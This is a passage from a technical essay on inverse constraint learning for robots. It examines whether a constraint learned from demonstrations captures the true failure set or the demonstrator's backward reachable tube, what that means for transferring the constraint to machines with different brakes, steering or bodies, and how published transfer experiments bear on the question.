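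So far, both agents have had the same failure set. A new body can change F, and then even an exact BRT and a perfect planner may not be enough to avoid failure. Derajić's definition of a collision depends on the robot's shape, so a centre position that is safe for a narrow robot can be a failure for a wide one. Suppose the demonstrator is a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m that can stop instantly. Its constraint allows its centre to be anywhere more than 0.3 m from a wall. A robot with a radius of 0.5 m that follows this constraint can plan a path with its centre 0.4 m from the wall, where its body would overlap the wall by 0.1 m. The constraint would also permit a route through a doorway 0.8 m wide, although the new robot is 1 m wide.

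For two round robots, an engineer can fix this by expanding the learned set by 0.2 m in every direction, leaving speed and heading unchanged. The expanded set contains the wide robot's failure set. It also rules out no state from which the wide robot could avoid failure, provided that robot is no more agile than the demonstrator and the dynamics and disturbances are the same everywhere in the room. This is because the expanded set consists of shifted copies of the demonstrator's BRT. From any state in a copy, the demonstrator couldn't avoid the original failure set shifted by the same amount. The wide robot's failure set contains every such shifted failure set, so the wide robot can't avoid failure from that state either. For robots with irregular shapes, the correction depends on heading, and the engineer has to know both shapes.

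### Agents with different strengths

Two real machines often can't be ranked by agility. One may brake better while the other turns better, so neither can copy everything the other does. Qadri and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the BRTs are nested.

Two vehicles drive at 8 m/s. One, the braker, can slow down at 8 m/s² but can't turn. The other, the turner, can turn at up to 1 radian per second but can't slow down, so its tightest circle has a radius of 8 m. For simplicity, both are points. The table shows how close each can come to each of two obstacles while heading straight for the obstacle's middle. The last column is for a turner that plans over the whole future under the braker's constraint.

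| Obstacle | Braker's own limit | Turner's own limit | Turner under the braker's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long wall | 4 m | 8 m | 8.9 m |
| Thin panel, 1 m wide | 4 m | 2.8 m | 4.9 m |

The turner has the larger BRT in front of the wall, because it must complete a quarter circle before it stops approaching. It has the smaller BRT in front of the panel, because it only has to move half a metre to one side.

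The braker's constraint is therefore too lax for the turner near the wall and too strict near the panel. A filter that checks only the present state would let the turner approach to just over 4 m from the wall, although the turner can't avoid a collision from less than 8 m. The same filter would keep the turner 4 m from the panel, although 2.8 m would be enough.

Planning over the whole future prevents the collision but makes the turner more cautious than either vehicle's own BRT requires, because the turner has to avoid the braker's BRT as well as the panel. Whenever the turner is within 4 m of the panel, its heading must point past the edge, because the braker could not turn from there. The turner has to turn by about 6.4 degrees before it comes that close, so it must start turning 4.9 m away. For the wall, the same requirement raises the limit from 8 m to 8.9 m.

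In general, g_a(BRT_b) contains both BRT_a and BRT_b, and it can also contain states that are in neither. It can't extend beyond the BRT of a hypothetical agent that has only the actions a and b share, because a and b can each do everything that agent can. This bound is tight enough to be useful if the two machines have similar brakes and steering, but it is useless for the braker and the turner because they have no evasive action in common.

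### Agents with different state variables

The sets g_a(BRT_b) and BRT_a can be compared only if the two agents have the same kind of state. The cart's constraint is a rule about distance and speed, but a drone's state also includes its tilt and rates of rotation, so an engineer first has to decide which cart state corresponds to each drone state. The engineer could keep the drone's distance and speed towards the wall and ignore the rest. The drone then has to avoid every state whose distance and speed fall in the cart's BRT.

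The earlier results carry over if this translation meets two conditions. First, it must translate every failure of the new agent into a forbidden state, or a planner may allow a collision. Second, every forbidden state must lie inside the new agent's own BRT, or the planner may be too cautious. The second condition easily fails when the translation leaves out something that helps the new agent escape, such as the ability to climb over the wall.

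Control engineers have a related method for applying a simple model's safety rule to a more complicated machine. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) transfers a barrier function from one system to another using a simulation function and an explicit safety margin. The simulation function bounds how far the two systems can drift apart when one follows the other, and the margin allows for that mismatch. The resulting condition goes into a safety filter for the target machine. In the paper's test, a quadrotor avoided collisions while the filter changed its intended actions only slightly.

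FaSTrack, a method that Derajić discusses, uses the same idea in planning. It plans quickly with a simplified model and enlarges every obstacle by the greatest distance that the real robot could stray from the plan. If the robot always stays within half a metre of the planned path, enlarging the obstacles by half a metre is enough to prevent collisions.

The required margin grows with the difference in ability. If the strong cart brakes fully from 8 m/s and the weak cart tries to follow it from the same point, the weak cart stops 12 m further on. An engineer could avoid adding a 12 m margin by limiting the model to braking that the weak cart can match. But a constraint learned from the strong cart's demonstrations already reflects the strong cart's braking ability, so the engineer has to recompute the BRT for the weak cart.

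Robot arms are an even harder case, because they differ in the number and length of their parts. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out in *CrossSafe* that the same hand movement can be safe for one arm and unsafe for another, since the rest of the arm moves differently. They therefore train a single safety value function that receives a description of the robot's body along with the scene. The description includes each part's position and velocity in space. They don't rely on joint velocities, because the same joint velocity moves the parts of different arms differently. They also divide positions by the arm's reach, so that similar postures of a long and a short arm give the network similar inputs.

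The filter returns a separate movement for each joint and works for arms with different numbers of joints. In simulations with five two-armed robots, Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four and tested it on the fifth, which had fewer collisions with the filter than without it. However, training requires a function that identifies failures. A constraint learned from one robot's demonstrations doesn't provide this function or show how the safe set changes with the robot's body.

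## Have learned constraints transferred in published tests?

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reported that learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies and different rewards. This result is consistent with the later finding of Qadri and colleagues that a learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, because the theory predicts that transfer would succeed in these early tests whether the algorithm had learned F or the BRT.

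### Which transfers can reveal the difference

The example of three carts with different brakes shows what a test of transfer needs. The table lists how close each new cart may come to the wall at 8 m/s if it plans over the whole future.

| New cart | Constraint is F | Constraint is the strong cart's BRT | Constraint is the middle cart's BRT | Constraint is the weak cart's BRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
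| Strong (8 m/s²) | 4 m | 4 m | 8 m | 16 m |
| Middle (4 m/s²) | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m | 16 m |
| Weak (2 m/s²) | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |

A BRT gives a different result from F in only three cells, and in all three the new cart has stronger brakes than the demonstrator. The new cart never touches the wall in those cells, so the difference would show up as lost reward rather than as collisions.

The demonstrator must also need a noticeable distance to stop, and the classifier must take the demonstrator's speed as input, because a classifier given only position would recover the wall itself.

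### An ant, a broken ant and a point

Anwar and colleagues learned their constraint from the simulated four-legged Ant, which has 113 state variables and 8 action variables. The Ant earns reward for moving away from its starting point. It walks backwards more easily than forwards, so they blocked that direction by forbidding every state with x below −3. The algorithm received 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each.

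They then trained two other agents under the learned constraint:

- Ant-Broken is the same robot with the motors of two legs fixed at zero torque.
- Point is a much simpler robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10. Part of this circle lies in the forbidden region.

Anwar and colleagues report that both agents matched an expert's performance. The results are averages over five random seeds, and the paper plots rewards and violation rates over training but doesn't give final values.

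The Point test can't reveal dependence on the BRT because Anwar and colleagues retrained the classifier on the Ant's x and y coordinates alone. They did this because the Ant and Point have little in common except their position. With good coverage, such a classifier would recover the position limit itself, however long the Ant needs to stop.

The transfer to Ant-Broken did not require removing any variables, because the two robots have the same ones. But Ant-Broken is less agile, since the healthy Ant could copy anything it does by applying no torque to the two legs that are disabled in Ant-Broken. This transfer therefore corresponds to a cell in the table where F and the BRT give the same result, and the theory predicts success with either one.

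The method also differs from the one in Theorem 4.2. Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards the classifier for marking states as allowed, so that the algorithm looks for the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. F and the BRT explain them equally well, so the term favours F, the smaller set. But it acts only on states in the demonstrations and in the current policy's runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find F.

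One of their comparison methods is closer to the theorem, and trains a classifier to tell an unconstrained agent's runs from the demonstrator's. After transfer, agents constrained by this classifier had no violations. But they earned less reward than an agent that had learned no constraint, even though that agent earned little because the test ends an episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the classifier had forbidden too much.

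Point's excess caution more likely comes from poor coverage in the demonstrations than from a large BRT. The Ant was rewarded for moving away from its start, not for circling it, so its demonstrations may have missed much of Point's route. A constraint that covers a large BRT should also cause excess caution, but the BRT can't explain it for Point because Point's classifier saw only position.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both transfers with ten random seeds and a method designed for environments with random outcomes. Their agents did slightly better than those trained with Anwar and colleagues' method, and much better than those trained with two other methods. But the researchers used the same source and target robots, so their results have the same limitation.

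Baert and colleagues noted that ICL benchmarks mostly use simple location constraints. Using such constraints would not by itself hide the BRT, since the cart's wall is also a location constraint. The choice of target robot and classifier inputs matters more.

Both papers motivate transfer with traffic rules that apply to all vehicles, and Anwar and colleagues' example is a speed limit. A speed limit is unusually easy to transfer because a car at the limit can usually stay within it by no longer accelerating, so the BRT is nearly the same as F for both a sports car and a lorry. A rule about the distance to the car in front would be harder to transfer because it involves braking.

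### Costs that depend on the future

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a learned constraint remains safe and useful after the reward and dynamics change. It starts from the work of Yue, Li and Liu (2024), who derived conditions under which a cost function is consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour.

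These conditions use three quantities. Q_c(s, a) is the expected total cost if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the demonstrator's policy, with later costs discounted. V_c(s) is the same total if the agent follows the demonstrator from the start. A_r(s, a) is the extra reward from taking a first instead of following the demonstrator. A cost function is feasible if, for every state and action:

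- Q_c(s, a) = V_c(s) if the demonstrator sometimes takes a in s.
- Q_c(s, a) > V_c(s) if the demonstrator never takes a in s, although A_r(s, a) is positive.
- Q_c(s, a) ≤ V_c(s) if the demonstrator never takes a in s and A_r(s, a) is zero or negative.

The second condition expresses the central idea of ICL, that a demonstrator who gives up reward must be avoiding something. But the condition concerns an action's long-run cost, which depends on what the agent can do afterwards.

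Suppose the middle cart is 8.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s, and the reward lies beyond the wall. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would bring more reward than braking, but the demonstrator never does it, so coasting must have a positive long-run cost. A cost for touching the wall would meet this condition, because after coasting the cart can no longer stop in time. A cost for entering the BRT would too, except that the cart incurs it sooner. The conditions therefore can't distinguish F from the BRT.

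If the strong cart coasts from the same state, it can still stop, so a cost on the wall gives coasting a long-run cost of zero. A cost on the middle cart's BRT penalizes coasting, because the strong cart enters that set 7.6 m from the wall.

### What the safety guarantee leaves out

Yue and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for hard constraints (Lemma 5.2). The critical region is the set of state-action pairs with positive A_r, where the demonstrator gives up reward. The source environment has one critical region, and the target environment has another, based on an expert in the target environment. Under the lemma, the learned cost function prevents the new agent from using any pair that is in both regions.

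The overlap excludes the state-action pairs for which a difference in dynamics matters most. Suppose the middle cart is the demonstrator and the weak cart is the new agent, 16.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s. If the weak cart coasts for 0.1 seconds, it will be 15.6 m from the wall and unable to stop in time. The middle cart can coast safely from the same state, so this state-action pair is critical only in the target environment, and the lemma does not cover it.

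For the strong cart, the risk is unnecessary caution. Coasting at 8.4 m is critical for the middle cart but harmless for the strong one, so this pair is also outside the overlap. The lemma doesn't establish whether the learned cost function will forbid it. Yue and colleagues assume only that the overlap contains at least one pair, so the guarantee may cover very little of what the new agent does.

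The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that each pair in the overlap has a positive cost of its own, while the second condition requires only a positive long-run cost. Suppose a robot on ice can step from square A to square B, from which it always slides into a pit, and the reward is beyond the pit. A cost on B alone is feasible, because the demonstrator never takes the step and the step leads to a cost. If the target environment has slicker ice, the same step may carry the robot directly into the pit without stopping on B. The learned cost function then does not forbid the step, even though it is critical in both environments. The lemma does hold for cost functions that put a positive cost directly on every critical pair.

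### How similar the dynamics must be

A constraint that forbids everything outside the demonstrations would be safe but useless, so Yue and colleagues also ask how much a learned cost function reduces performance in the target environment. They call the cost function ε-transferable if, when policies are scored with the learned cost, the policy that is best under the true cost comes within ε of the best possible score. A large gap means that the learned cost penalises allowed behaviour.

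Theorem 5.7 gives a bound on this gap:

ε = (2/η) · max { d₁² sin²(θ) / 2, 2ε₁/σ }

Here θ is an angle that measures how much the source and target dynamics differ, and is zero if they are the same. The distance d₁ measures the error in the learned cost, ignoring differences that can't change which policy is best in the target environment. The term ε₁ is the gap that would remain with the target's reward but the source's dynamics. The constants η and σ depend on the problem, including how thoroughly policies explore.

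The bound is small if ε₁ is small and either the learned cost is accurate or the dynamics are similar. In practice it can be very loose. Yue and colleagues' test grids have 49 states, eight actions and a discount factor of 0.7. With these values, the formula for σ includes a division by about 3.2 million, so the second term is small only if ε₁ is tiny.

A more serious limitation for carts and cars is that Yue and colleagues assume every policy visits every feasible state with at least some minimum frequency. A state is feasible if at least one action in it has no cost. If only touching the wall has a cost, the middle cart's state 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s is feasible. Every policy would then have to visit that state, but a safe policy never can.

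The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the true cost is on F and some states outside F lead unavoidably into it. Putting the true cost on the BRT instead would avoid this problem but violate the assumption that the true cost is the same in both environments, because the BRT changes with the brakes.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under many models of behaviour, learned rewards are too ambiguous to guarantee robust transfer when the dynamics change, however slightly. The carts have a similar ambiguity, because F and the demonstrator's BRT were equivalent for the demonstrator. If the new cart brakes at 4.1 m/s² instead of 4, it needs only 7.8 m to stop from 8 m/s, so under F it can use states between 7.8 and 8 m that the demonstrator's BRT forbids. The loss here is also small, so the lack of a general guarantee doesn't mean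 that every small change will cause serious harm.

### Transfer between grids and between cheetahs

Yue and colleagues tested transfer in four 7-by-7 grids, where an agent moves to a goal while avoiding forbidden cells. Between the source and target environments, the share of random moves rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid.

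One published test compared a learned cost function with a learned reward correction, which puts a fixed penalty on states instead of forbidding them. With the cost function, the agent's cost in the target grids fell to zero and its reward approached the expert's. With the reward correction, the agent kept entering forbidden cells.

An example shows why the penalty fails. In a grid of 2 by 5 cells with a goal worth 10, a penalty of 3 on a forbidden cell is just enough to make the detour better, with a value of 2.401 compared with 1.9 for the route through the cell. In the target grid, the goal is worth 20 and moves in four cells have a 30 per cent chance of being random. The route through the forbidden cell then has a value of 6.8, compared with 4.046 for the detour. A hard constraint avoids this problem because no reward can compensate for breaking it.

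These tests provide little evidence about the BRT. Agents on a grid have no momentum. Raising the share of random moves from 5 to 10 per cent changes the dynamics, but only the probabilities of moves, not which cells an agent can end up in. Because the BRT is based on the worst outcome, it is the same in the source and target grids.

Yue and colleagues also tested the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must not enter the region where x is −3 or less. The learned cost function again led to safer behaviour in the target environment than the reward correction did. This robot does have momentum, but its body and motors were the same in the target environment. Only the reward, which was 10 per cent higher, and random noise in the robot's observations differed. The noise makes the robot's state harder to estimate, but it doesn't change how quickly the robot can stop.

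Their example with a soft constraint shows a failure caused by different dynamics. Entering one cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.8, so the demonstrator avoids the cell. The algorithm learns a cost of 0.85, which also exceeds the limit and so explains the demonstrator's choice. These numbers omit a discount factor that applies equally to all of them.

In the target grid, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The expected learned cost falls to 0.765, so the new agent makes the attempt, even though the expected true cost of 0.9 is still above the limit. This supports the general claim that learned constraints can depend on the dynamics they were learned in, but the cause here is an error in the size of the cost, not a confusion between F and the BRT.

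### Planning for a mismatch

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) presents a method for cases where the training and deployment dynamics differ. Xu and Liu found that this mismatch can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their algorithm, AR-ICRL, represents the mismatch as an opponent that interferes with the agent. It trains a policy to stay safe despite the opponent, then adjusts the constraint until the learned behaviour matches the demonstrations.

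Planning against an opponent that can cancel up to 2 m/s² of the middle cart's braking has the same effect as the gusts from behind, which doubled the cart's BRT at 8 m/s to 16 m. That distance is enough for any cart that can brake at 2 m/s² or more, but a cart with the full 4 m/s² needs only half of it. The method needs a reasonable limit on the mismatch, and Yue and colleagues describe the variations it covers as predefined and limited.

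Xu and Liu's finding is compatible with Qadri and colleagues' finding, but it does not by itself show that the constraint was a BRT. A policy can also be unsafe because it was trained on a different machine. For example, if a policy trained on the middle cart waits until 8.4 m to brake from 8 m/s, it will crash the weak cart even if the constraint is exactly F.

Training a robust policy also doesn't remove the effect of the demonstrator's dynamics from the recordings. If the learner's simulator has stronger brakes, part of the demonstrator's BRT becomes safe for the learner, but Theorem 4.2's classifier still marks that part as unsafe because the demonstrator never went there. Training against the opponent can make the learner more careful, but it doesn't identify which of the states marked unsafe the demonstrator avoided only because of its weaker brakes.

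*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns a task reward and a separate constraint from demonstrations with one object, then reuses the constraint with new objects that have different dynamic properties. The paper reports that the resulting behaviour resembles the demonstrations. This test is closer to the kind of change that matters here, but resemblance is an ambiguous measure of success. If a new object is easier to control, an agent that stays as cautious as the demonstrator will resemble the demonstrations more closely than one that uses the extra freedom.

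### A test that could tell F from the BRT

A simple start would be to reverse the Ant transfer by learning a constraint from Ant-Broken's demonstrations and then training the healthy Ant on a task under that constraint. The classifier would need both positions and velocities as inputs. If it learned F, the healthy Ant should get as much reward as it does under the true position limit. If it learned Ant-Broken's BRT, the healthy Ant should get less reward on tasks that require it to approach the limit quickly and stop.

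However, poor coverage could cause the same loss, as the comparison methods in the original experiment suggest. Qadri and colleagues' two simulated cars would allow a better-controlled test, because a solver can compute their BRTs. An experimenter could train the agile car under four constraints:

- the true obstacle
- the constraint learned from the agile car
- the constraint learned from the less agile car
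- the computed BRT of the less agile car

The tasks should reward driving towards the obstacle and turning away late, because the two BRTs differ most there. They should also start outside all four forbidden sets, so that a feasible policy exists. If the constraint learned from the less agile car is its BRT, the third and fourth conditions should cause similar losses on the same tasks, while the second should cause almost none. If poor coverage causes the losses, they should instead be concentrated where demonstrations are missing, and adding demonstrations there should reduce them.

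The cart could provide a more specific check, because its BRT has a known formula. Halving the demonstrator's braking should double the learned distance from the wall at every speed, and doubling the speed should quadruple that distance. A general safety margin or a random gap in the recordings would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Retraining the classifier without speed as an input should make the pattern disappear.

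A second experiment should test the dangerous case, in which a less agile agent uses an agile demonstrator's constraint. Training a new policy would hide the danger, so the constraint should instead serve as a filter that checks only the present state. The weak cart should crash if the filter uses the strong cart's BRT, but stop in time if the filter uses the weak cart's own BRT and intervenes just before the boundary.

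The highway task that Baert and colleagues used could extend these tests to a more realistic setting, since one version requires a minimum distance between cars. An experimenter could learn the distance rule from cars with weak brakes and apply it to cars with strong ones. The task's starting states would need to change first, because in some of them the car already breaks the rule, so even an expert trained with the true constraint can't avoid violations.

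## Can the failure set be recovered?

If engineers knew F, they could compute the BRT of any new machine and avoid the excess caution of a constraint learned from a less agile demonstrator. But they can't work out F from the demonstrator's BRT and dynamics alone, because many failure sets have the same BRT. If a set C contains F and lies within the tube BRT_b of a demonstrator b, then g_b(C), the tube computed from C, is also BRT_b, by the same argument as for transfer to a less agile machine.

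The choice of failure set makes no difference to the demonstrator, but it matters for a more agile machine. The table lists four failure sets that all give the middle cart (4 m/s²) the same BRT, and shows how close to the wall the strong cart (8 m/s²) can come at 8 m/s under each.

| Failure set | Middle cart's limit | Strong cart's limit |
|---|---|---|
| The wall only | 8 m | 4 m |
| The wall and half the middle cart's stopping distance | 8 m | 4 m |
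| The wall and speeds of 4 m/s or more in the last 2 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| The middle cart's whole BRT | 8 m | 8 m |

In the third row, the strong cart needs 3 m to slow from 8 to 4 m/s, and it has to finish slowing before the last 2 m.

The BRT and the dynamics are enough to identify some failure states. If b can go directly from a state in BRT_b to one outside it, the first state must be in F. Otherwise b could stay safe from that state, and it would not be in BRT_b. For example, a cart that touches the wall while rolling away from it leaves the BRT immediately, so touching the wall must be a failure. But a middle cart 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s can't leave its BRT without hitting the wall first, so we can't tell whether that state is in F without evidence from other machines or prior knowledge about the constraint.

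### Demonstrators with different dynamics

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under a variety of dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and taking the minimum of the learned functions. The combined constraint forbids a state only if every learned constraint forbids it, so the forbidden set is the intersection of the demonstrators' BRTs. They expect this intersection to approximate F, but they did not test this.

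Whether it works depends on what the demonstrators can do. F is part of every BRT, so it always remains in the intersection. A state outside F drops out only if at least one demonstrator can still avoid failure from there. Therefore

⋂ BRT_i = F exactly when, for every state s outside F, some demonstrator i has s ∉ BRT_i.

The three carts don't meet this condition. Their BRTs are nested, so the intersection is just the strong cart's BRT, d ≤ v²/16. Shrinking the forbidden distance at 8 m/s to 10 cm would require a cart that brakes at 320 m/s², more than thirty times the acceleration of gravity.

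Intersecting the BRTs of demonstrators with different strengths gives a closer estimate of F. Of the two vehicles at 8 m/s, one can only brake and the other can only turn. When they head straight for the long wall, the intersection of their BRTs extends 4 m, because the braker can stop from any farther away. In front of the middle of the thin panel, it extends 2.8 m, because the turner can steer around the panel from any farther away. The intersection is still larger than F. At 2.7 m from the panel, neither vehicle can avoid a collision, but a vehicle that could brake and turn at the same time would just clear the edge.

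A new machine a doesn't need F exactly. If it plans over the whole future, any set between F and BRT_a will work, as with transfer from a single demonstrator. The demonstrations are therefore enough if, wherever a could stay safe, at least one demonstrator could too. The strong cart's demonstrations alone are enough for every cart with brakes of up to 8 m/s². An engineer with a limited budget should look for one very agile demonstrator before recording a range of mediocre ones.

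The intersection also reduces excess caution from poor coverage, because it leaves out any safe state that one demonstrator never visited but another did. If each of five classifiers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding a given safe state, and their errors are independent, all five forbid it only once in 100,000 cases.

The same arithmetic also removes real failure states from the intersection. Suppose each of five classifiers independently misses 5 per cent of F. A failure state stays in the intersection only if all five classifiers catch it, which happens with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the intersection misses about 23 per cent of F. If all five missed the same states, the figure would stay at 5 per cent, and if no two missed the same state, it would be 25 per cent. Even a planner that looks far ahead could plan a path through a real obstacle that the intersection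 misses.

A more careful rule would allow a state only if at least two classifiers allow it. With the same independent errors, this rule misses about 2.3 per cent of F. It also excludes more states, because at least two demonstrators must be able to escape from a state for it to be allowed. For the three carts, the rule gives the middle cart's BRT instead of the strong cart's.

All the demonstrators must also have the same failure set. If one is narrow enough to drive through a gap where the others would get stuck, the intersection excludes the gap from the failure set for all of them.

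### The comparison with rewards

Qadri and colleagues compare F to a reward function and the BRT to a value function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, has a similar ambiguity. In the standard model, where an entropy term makes the demonstrator try every action, demonstrations in one environment only partly determine the reward.

Suppose someone adds 5 to the reward of every action that leads to square B, and subtracts 5 from every action taken in B. An agent gains 5 when it enters B and loses 5 when it leaves, so its decisions don't change. Now suppose the floor is icy, and coasting from square A, which used to lead to B, leads to square C instead. The agent still gets the extra 5 for coasting but doesn't land in B, where it would lose it, so it would coast from A more often than the real demonstrator does on the same ice. Demonstrations on the icy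 floor therefore distinguish the altered reward from the original.

Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits this result to earlier work, including *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022).

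The reward result doesn't extend to identifying F from two carts with different brakes. That result relies on how often the demonstrator takes each action in the states it reaches, because these frequencies reflect the actions' long-run value. A safe demonstrator never enters its own BRT, so its recordings contain no action frequencies there. Reward learning has the same limitation, since changing the reward in states that no demonstrator can reach doesn't change the recordings.

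A theorem by Villin and colleagues separates the two kinds of error. When an agent uses the learned reward under new dynamics, part of its loss shrinks with more demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that demonstrations under the available dynamics can't reveal, however many there are. For constraints, the counterpart of this remaining error is the part of the intersection that lies outside F. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about rewards in environments with finitely many states, not hard constraints.

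Villin and colleagues' method chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration by estimating which would reveal the most new information. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that did this from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of a fixed rotation through the mazes with 100. In another test, with ten very unequal sets of dynamics, each method learned from 100 demonstrations. The worst loss across 1,000 new sets of dynamics was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 with rotation and 0.244 with demonstrations under a single set. Choosing among the available dynamics brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

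Under a similar rule for constraints, the next demonstrations would come from whichever machine could escape from the most states still in the intersection. For the carts, the rule would select the strong one and then no others.

Another approach is to separate the effects of dynamics and goals during learning. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, then combines the two into a reward for a pairing of dynamics and goal that no demonstrator showed. The method needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and a few expert states from the new pairing. The target dynamics must already have appeared in demonstrations with another goal, so the method would not cover a cart whose brakes differ from every demonstrator's.

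### Leaving speed out of the constraint

Reward-learning methods often avoid the dependence on dynamics by using a few chosen features instead of the full state. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints the same way, using features that don't depend on the dynamics and on which the new machine can match the demonstrator's behaviour.

For the cart, such a feature is the distance to the wall. A classifier that receives only this distance can recover the wall itself, because it forbids a distance only if the demonstrator never goes there at any speed. At 10 cm from the wall, the weak cart (2 m/s²) can safely move at up to about 0.63 m/s, and the strong cart at up to about 1.26 m/s. If the demonstrations include slow approaches, all three carts therefore lead to the same constraint, d ≤ 0, without a second demonstrator or strong brakes.

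In general, the method forbids a feature value if every state with that value is in the demonstrator's BRT. This gives F under two conditions, and someone has to know beforehand that they hold.

One condition is that failure depends only on the chosen features. Suppose people work within 5 m of the wall, and the real rule limits the cart to 2 m/s there. The demonstrator visits those positions slowly, so a constraint learned on position alone allows the cart to drive there at any speed. This mistake is more dangerous than learning the BRT, which at least contains every real failure.

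The other condition is that the demonstrator safely visits every allowed feature value. If every task ends at a loading bay 3 m from the wall, the learned boundary is at 3 m, however good the brakes are. A vehicle's dynamics can also make a position unreachable. The car in Yang and Sibai's experiments drives at a fixed speed and has a minimum turning radius of 1 unit. It can drive alongside a wall, so its demonstrations can include positions close to the wall, but it can't enter a dead-end alley less than 2 units wide and come out again. A learned constraint on position would forbid the whole alley, even for a car that can reverse.

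In 2018, Chou and colleagues simulated a robot that would slip wherever the ground had a slope of 0.05 or more. They gave their learning algorithm an elevation map and specified that the constraint depended on slope. The algorithm divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005 and, with this prior knowledge, found the exact threshold from a single demonstration. That threshold might not suit another robot, since one with better tyres might slip only on steeper ground.

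Knowing something about the shape of the constraint can help in a similar way. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, assume that the unsafe set belongs to a known family, such as boxes, with unknown parameters. The algorithm considers all parameter values that fit the evidence. A state counts as certainly unsafe if it is unsafe under all of them, certainly safe if it is safe under all of them, and undecided otherwise.

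The paper proves that these certain answers are correct for motion in discrete time steps if the family contains the true unsafe set. They can be wrong if the family is too simple. A family more general than necessary keeps the guarantee but may leave more states undecided. For the cart, the family "everything closer than θ" leaves only the wall's position to find. A family that allows two boxes in distance and speed also contains the wall combined with a speed limit in the last 2 m. The middle cart's recordings fit that set as well as they fit the wall, so the extra box would remain undecided.

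Whichever assumption leads to F, an engineer still has to compute the new machine's BRT from it before building a safety filter.

### Reasoning about whole trajectories

The classifier in Theorem 4.2 labels each state by who visits it. The method that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 uses whole trajectories instead, and the demonstrator's dynamics determine which ones count as evidence. Given the demonstrator's cost function, dynamics and action limits, the algorithm searches for lower-cost trajectories that the demonstrator could have driven between the same start and goal. Since the demonstrator chose the best safe trajectory, every lower-cost one must contain at least one unsafe state.

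To find a matching unsafe set, the algorithm divides the states into cells and gives each cell z a number O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then solves an integer program:

find O(z) ∈ {0, 1} for every cell z, such that

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

Suppose the middle cart's goal is on the far side of a wall 4 m thick, and a longer side track branches off 8.4 m before the wall. The demonstrator takes the side track. Coasting straight on at 8 m/s would be quicker, so the straight trajectory must contain an unsafe state. Sampled every 0.1 seconds, it passes through the junction, then ten states in the BRT in front of the wall, then five states inside the wall. The classifier would mark all fifteen states after the junction as unsafe. The integer program requires only that at least one of them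 be unsafe, so it favours neither the BRT nor F.

The algorithm tests each cell separately by setting it to safe and checking whether the program still has a solution. If there is none, the algorithm marks the cell as guaranteed unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove that all such cells lie inside the true unsafe set, provided that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states and that each sampled trajectory has at least one time point in every cell it crosses. Under these conditions, the method never certifies a state as unsafe if it is in the BRT but outside the true unsafe set.

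Without the second condition, the guarantee covers only an enlarged version of the unsafe set. When Chou and colleagues did not enforce this condition in an experiment with a simulated car, the algorithm wrongly certified some free cells near the obstacle as unsafe.

The certified states are also limited. A single trajectory with a better objective value identifies an unsafe state only if the demonstrator can go directly from that state to a safe one. A slow cart that bumps into the wall and rolls back can provide such evidence if, in some task, bumping the wall gives a better objective value than staying clear. A fast cart in front of the wall can't provide it because the cart can't go directly to a safe state.

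Agile demonstrators therefore also reveal more of the unsafe set. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) points out that greater control authority makes more of the set's outer shell reachable. If the dynamics allow only one trajectory between the start and the goal in the available time, the demonstration reveals no unsafe states.

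The integer program could also combine recordings from different machines that share a failure set. In the side-track example, the middle cart's evidence leaves fifteen candidates. The strong cart can safely drive at 8 m/s when it is more than 4 m from the wall, so its recordings could rule out the five candidates from 7.6 m to 4.4 m. The other five in front of the wall would remain, as they do in the intersection of the two BRTs.

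Errors would be easier to notice than with an intersection of classifiers. If faulty recordings marked every state of a trajectory with a lower objective value as safe, the program would have no solution, and the engineer would know something was wrong. In 2018, Chou and colleagues tested several kinds of dynamics but did not combine recordings from them in this way.

The main practical limit is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even for the simulated car, which has three variables, sampling the lower-cost trajectories took about two hours on a laptop.

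### Counterfactual runs from a learned model

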